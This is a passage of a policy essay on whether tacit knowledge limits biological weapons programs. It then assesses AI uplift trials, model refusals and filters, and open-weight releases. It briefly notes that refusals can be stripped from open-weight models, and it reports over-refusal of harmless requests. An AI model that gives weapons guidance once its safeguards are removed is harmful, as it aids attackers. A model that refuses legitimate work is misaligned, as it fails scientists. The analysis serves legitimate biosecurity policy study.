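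Another route is prosecution under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try foreigners for crimes committed abroad. Amanda Moodie Muldowney, a specialist in weapons law at National Defense University, describes it in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues. Germany, France and Sweden have brought cases against members of the Syrian regime for using chemical weapons, and she thinks the prospect of similar cases might deter some people from helping with biological ones. The Syrian cases concern past attacks. Prosecuting people for developing weapons could stop a program earlier, but it would be harder to prove what the work was for, and the threat of prison might also discourage insiders from coming forward.

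### Aid to former Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and other countries paid to secure its weapons facilities and to employ its weapons scientists so they would not sell their skills. The largest effort was the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which expanded to biological facilities in the late 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits it with securing pathogen collections and making laboratories safer. But she thinks its research grants may have preserved the expertise that worried the donors.

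Most of the grants kept scientists at their old institutes, where they did biodefense research on many of the same pathogens, often with the same colleagues. Communal knowledge lasts only as long as a team keeps working together, so the program was in effect paying to preserve that knowledge.

She also objects that the aid followed facilities rather than people. Scientists who left an institute lost their support, even though a covert program could still recruit them, while colleagues with skills of little use for weapons could keep theirs. The program also risked neglecting places outside the core weapons complex, such as the Soviet anti-plague institutes. She would concentrate on the people and facilities that pose the greatest threat, fund less biodefense research, and give scientists incentives to leave the weapons field.

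Whether dispersing former weapons scientists and moving them out of the field would be safer depends on the threat. A state that wanted to rebuild its old program would benefit from an intact team. But a foreign program might need only a few experienced people to teach its staff, and scattered scientists are harder to track than a group at a known institute. Moving them out of the field would also leave their countries with fewer people who know how to handle dangerous outbreaks. Even the youngest veterans of the Soviet program are now near retirement age, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's advice is mainly useful for the next weapons program that closes.

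The aid program also bears on Montgomery's second objection, that US policy already covers expertise. He cites a 2014 Pentagon strategy that, in his reading, gives expertise the same weight as technology and materials. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not answer this point in the roundtable, but her criticism of the aid suggests she could have replied that governments pay attention to expertise but misunderstand how it survives. That complaint is reasonable. However, her book makes a different claim, that current policies focus almost exclusively on materials, papers and technology, and this looks too strong.

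### Novices, sub-experts and experts

Her measures would be easier to aim if analysts could tell which programs were likely to succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests they start with the people, whom she sorts into three categories:

| Category | Knowledge | Her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | General education in the discipline, no practical expertise | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Sub-expert | Advanced knowledge of a specialty, no practical experience of weapons work | Most scientists in Iraq and South Africa |
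| Expert | Advanced knowledge and practical expertise directly applicable to weapons work | Some scientists in the American and Soviet programs |

An analyst should then ask whether each person's expertise fits the job, since an expert working on an unfamiliar organism may have to learn in much the same way as a novice. The program also needs people for every stage, and managers who can get them to work together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even a sketchy picture of a program's expertise, staffing and management would be more useful than an inventory of equipment.

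The categories are better for explaining why a program is slow than for predicting whether it will eventually succeed. The American program's first recruits had no experience with biological weapons, so in 1942 an analyst would have classed them as sub-experts, the same category as the Iraqis. They became experts over the next twenty years, partly because their program allowed people to learn better than the Iraqi one did. That is harder for an outsider to see than a list of degrees.

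### Terrorist groups and states

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, whose article opens the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, think different policies suit terrorist groups and states. An apocalyptic group may want a catastrophe, so arguments about the drawbacks and benefits of an attack won't dissuade it. But such groups usually have less money and fewer trained people than states, and governments can deny them materials, equipment and expertise. Yassif, Korol and Kane doubt this would stop a rich state, and would instead try to change its incentives by making its activities more transparent, making attacks easier to trace, and holding violators to account.

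Dissuasion has a weakness when it comes to terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying through six years of failure, so a government statement about tacit knowledge seems unlikely to have changed the group's plans. Controls on materials may also do more against novices than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's ranking of the barriers implies, because a group that can't get a pathogen never reaches the stages where its lack of skill would stop it.

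The history of state programs gives Ben Ouagrham-Gormley more support, since Iraq's wealth did not make its program unstoppable. But Yassif, Korol and Kane also believe that advances in biotechnology are making sophisticated weapons easier to engineer and putting them within reach of more people. If that is true, the lack of skills that held Iraq back will be less of an obstacle in future, and governments will have more reason to control the new tools.

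## Restricting AI models and open weights, 2023 to 2026

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are the newest tools that governments might control. Unlike a paper, a chatbot can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that these abilities remove the main barrier to biological weapons.

### Her view of AI

She has made much the same case since January 2024, when she discussed AI on the Hear This Idea podcast. A model supplies explicit knowledge, but she thinks reading its answers does not give anyone laboratory skill. In her essay for the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, she writes that much of this skill consists of visual and other sensory cues that scientists struggle to put into words, so a model won't have learned them from text. She is also skeptical about biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data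 that can, for example, propose new proteins. People need specialist knowledge to use them well, and someone still has to test the proposals in a laboratory.

Her 2026 article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, puts more emphasis on judgment. It argues that AI advice can contain critical errors that a novice can't spot. An expert is more likely to spot them, but must still check the advice by experiment. She also criticizes most assessments for considering only how AI might help someone design an agent, which is just the first stage of making a weapon. In the podcast, she gave the example of researchers who had used a drug-discovery tool to list tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons. She said they did not know whether anyone could make the chemicals on the list.

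Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast that she couldn't rule out the use of AI in a biological weapon, and that analysts should estimate how much a given tool would help, since even 10% would be a lot. She would worry more about a technology that made biological agents behave predictably, especially in the open air, because that would remove much of the difficulty, though not all. The host suggested another possible concern, an automated assistant that could visually check whether the cells in a dish were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of knowledge.

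In her 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that before any regulation, researchers should observe scientists who use AI in their experiments to learn what it helps with and where they get stuck. She suggests that the National Academies or NIH could organize these studies, and argues that any rules should be based on the findings.

In these three works, she does not discuss open weights (trained model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can download, run and modify the model). She also does not say whether companies should build safeguards into their models. When the podcast host mentioned companies' efforts to stop models from giving out protocols, she replied only that a protocol is incomplete without tacit knowledge. Readers can therefore only infer her views on particular safeguards.

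### Refusals, filters, training data and thresholds

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that block suspicious questions or answers. By Ouagrham-Gormley's reasoning, this is like cutting the methods from a paper, because it withholds explicit knowledge that few people could use. It also hinders legitimate work. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in tests, but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures cover every kind of harm, so the rates for biology may differ.

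However, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory is a better argument against relying on filters than against having them. A company can quickly loosen a bad filter or exempt scientists it has vetted, so its mistakes are easier to correct than a journal's. Her warning about regulation also doesn't obviously apply to a company that refuses requests on its own initiative.

Developers can also leave dangerous research out of a model's training data. The papers stay available, so Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that restrictions keep information from health authorities applies less here. But the benefit is probably small too, since anyone who has one of the omitted papers can paste it into the chat.

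Release thresholds fit her approach better, depending on what the developer measures. A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold based on written exam scores measures explicit knowledge, which she thinks people already overrate. She would presumably prefer one based on what people with different skills can do in a laboratory with the model's help, including at the later stages of the work.

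### An invented example

How much an AI model helps a project depends on how the barriers combine. Suppose a project needs information, skill and organization, and its chances of having enough of each are, using made-up numbers, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1. If it needs all three and they are independent, its chance of success is their product, 0.0025, or one in 400. A model that supplied perfect information would raise the first number to 1 and the chance of success to 0.005, or one in 200. But if the weakest condition sets the limit, the chance is 0.05 with or without the model.

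Parts of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history look like the second case. Iraq owned equipment that was useless until the right specialist arrived, and better manuals might not have helped. But she also says the conditions interact, which neither calculation captures. No one has the data to show which calculation is closer to the truth.

If the chances do multiply, restricting information has some value even if she is right that skill is the bigger barrier. Raising the chance of success from one in 400 to one in 200 would matter a great deal if success meant a pandemic. On these numbers, though, better information could at most double the chance of success, while perfect skill would multiply it by twenty. So it matters most whether models can improve their users' skill.

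### Written tests and laboratory trials

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person performs with an AI model than with other resources. They have found a lot of uplift in written tests and much less in laboratories.

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio released in 2025. Its questions are about why an experiment has gone wrong, and often include a photograph. Virologists wrote them to draw on practical know-how. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that experts scored 22% on questions in their own specialties, teams of experts scored about 40%, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45%. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

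Novices also do much better on such tests with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covered only work done on computers, found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with only the internet scored 0.051, while those with models scored 0.277. The novices' score with models is still well below Moulange's figure for o3 working alone. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but the gap fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices have trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

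The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of them from the organization Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without safety filters. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus, with no one to teach them.

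| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

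So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference, but better evidence that they didn't turn novices into competent virologists. The claim that models can do this is closer to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, and about a fifth of that share did.

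Some details of the trial also support her. Models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and participants ordered them. Those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least. In *Bio hazards*, an article that discusses the trial, she says that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. In the podcast she had suggested that bad advice might help nonproliferation by leading people to waste their resources. That doesn't seem to have happened overall in the trial, because participants with models still tended to get further.

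The cell culture result fits her theory less well. The researchers had expected novices to find this task hard, because people usually learn to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the group without AI managed it, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos may be enough to teach some of the skills that she describes as passing between people who work side by side.

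However, the trial left out much of what she considers hardest. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one process or work as a team. The trial measured individual skill and provides little evidence about integration or communal knowledge.

Other trials show a similar difference between planning and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier studies. In one of Anthropic's 2025 trials, which involved no laboratory work, people with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. An Anthropic laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift, but had only eight participants.

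The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) puts more weight on the planning studies. It warns that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they can use a leading AI model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept that finding, since a plan is explicit knowledge, but she would deny that it is much evidence of whether anyone could carry out the plan.

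Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. This follows from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about judgment. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a written planning task with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although even their best plans were not fully workable. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists would be more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one.

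That is close to the research she wants governments to do before they regulate, but models improve faster than such research can be completed. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, the paper came out the following February, and the models it tested are now well behind the best available. If governments wait for thorough observation, their rules will always be about older models.

### The case that the barrier is weakening

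In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the tacit knowledge argument and so underestimate the danger. They say that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which a model can describe in words.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a large bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and relied heavily on the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the RAND paper, his notes show that he chose between methods and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the manipulations used in work with animal viruses. They also questioned three models from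 2024 about producing live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. One of the three, Llama 3.1 405B, has open weights.

Breivik is a good counterexample to the idea that difficult technical work always requires a teacher, but a weaker one for biology, because his materials were not alive and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends heavily on how living agents change. The poliovirus dialogues tested what the models could explain, not whether a novice could follow the explanation, which is where she thinks the difficulty begins. That difference matters because even a researcher who had already done poliovirus work could not repeat it in Belgium.

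Moulange relies more on the Virology Capabilities Test. He thinks it refutes the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit knowledge barrier, because its questions concern the practical problems that hold up working virologists. He accepts that it can't test physical skills such as handling a pipette. He also points out that a model could help a group today avoid some of Aum Shinrikyo's known mistakes, such as using a harmless vaccine strain.

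In a 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this argument without naming anyone who makes it. She says that analysts have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that a person could write down if asked, and have left out unconscious habits and communal knowledge. She also argues that Aum Shinrikyo failed at every stage, so correcting one mistake would not have given it a weapon.

Her reply works against the strongest version of the claim, that models have made expertise unnecessary, but less well against the claim that they make expertise faster to acquire. She agrees that people build skill through repeated attempts, and if a model can diagnose a failed experiment better than most virologists, a persistent learner may need fewer of them. Her argument that novices can't detect errors also depends on models making many errors, so it weakens as errors become rarer.

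### Open weights and monitored access

Safeguards are much weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the refusals and run the model where nobody sees their questions. Beam is an open-weight model, so Reflection's refusal rates describe how it behaves before anyone modifies it.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that versions of another open-weight family, modified to remove refusals, gave realistic-looking instructions for non-biological weapons in its developers' tests, but none that were sufficient on their own or went beyond what was already on the web. The developers left biological weapons out of the threat they considered, on the grounds that making them requires specialized equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley might well agree that the risk from such a model is low, but equipment is the wrong reason by her account, since Iraq had plenty of it.

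The best argument for withholding weights is that a developer can't take them back once they are published. If a new trial found that a model gave experienced biologists substantial help, a company could restrict its own service that day, but copies of published weights would stay in circulation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley prefers to gather evidence first, but the longer that takes, the stronger the case for holding back anything irreversible in the meantime. She could fairly reply that this is the worst-case reasoning she objects to, and that withholding weights would deprive scientists of tools they can adapt and run themselves.

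The best argument against withholding model weights is that it may not achieve much. If the best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, the delay would hardly have affected the successful weapons programs, which took decades. One company's restraint also does little if a competitor soon releases an equally good model. Even a short gap would give governments some warning of what open models will be able to do, though a trial like Active Site's takes longer than three months to run and publish.

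The irreversibility of releasing open weights therefore matters most for the first open model that gives real help with the skilled parts of the work. Once that model is public, withholding another of similar ability protects very little. Nobody has shown that any model can give such help, but the trials so far could easily have missed it because they mostly tested novices.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument for export controls might also support monitored access, in which a company keeps the weights, checks who its users are and watches for suspicious patterns, though she has not said so. She values export controls because they push a covert program toward poorly matched suppliers and force it to do extra work. A program that feared exposure through its chatbot account might avoid the best models, split its questions between several accounts, or forbid its scientists to ask for help, any of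 which would slow its learning. Monitoring could also give governments a lead on who is running a program. Her proposals for disrupting teams require such a lead, and governments usually lack one.

Monitoring would only work while the monitored models were clearly better than those a weapons program could download. If the gap were only about three months, a cautious program manager would lose little by running an open model privately. Monitoring would also expose ordinary scientists' unpublished ideas to AI companies, and some scientists might switch to open models for that reason alone.
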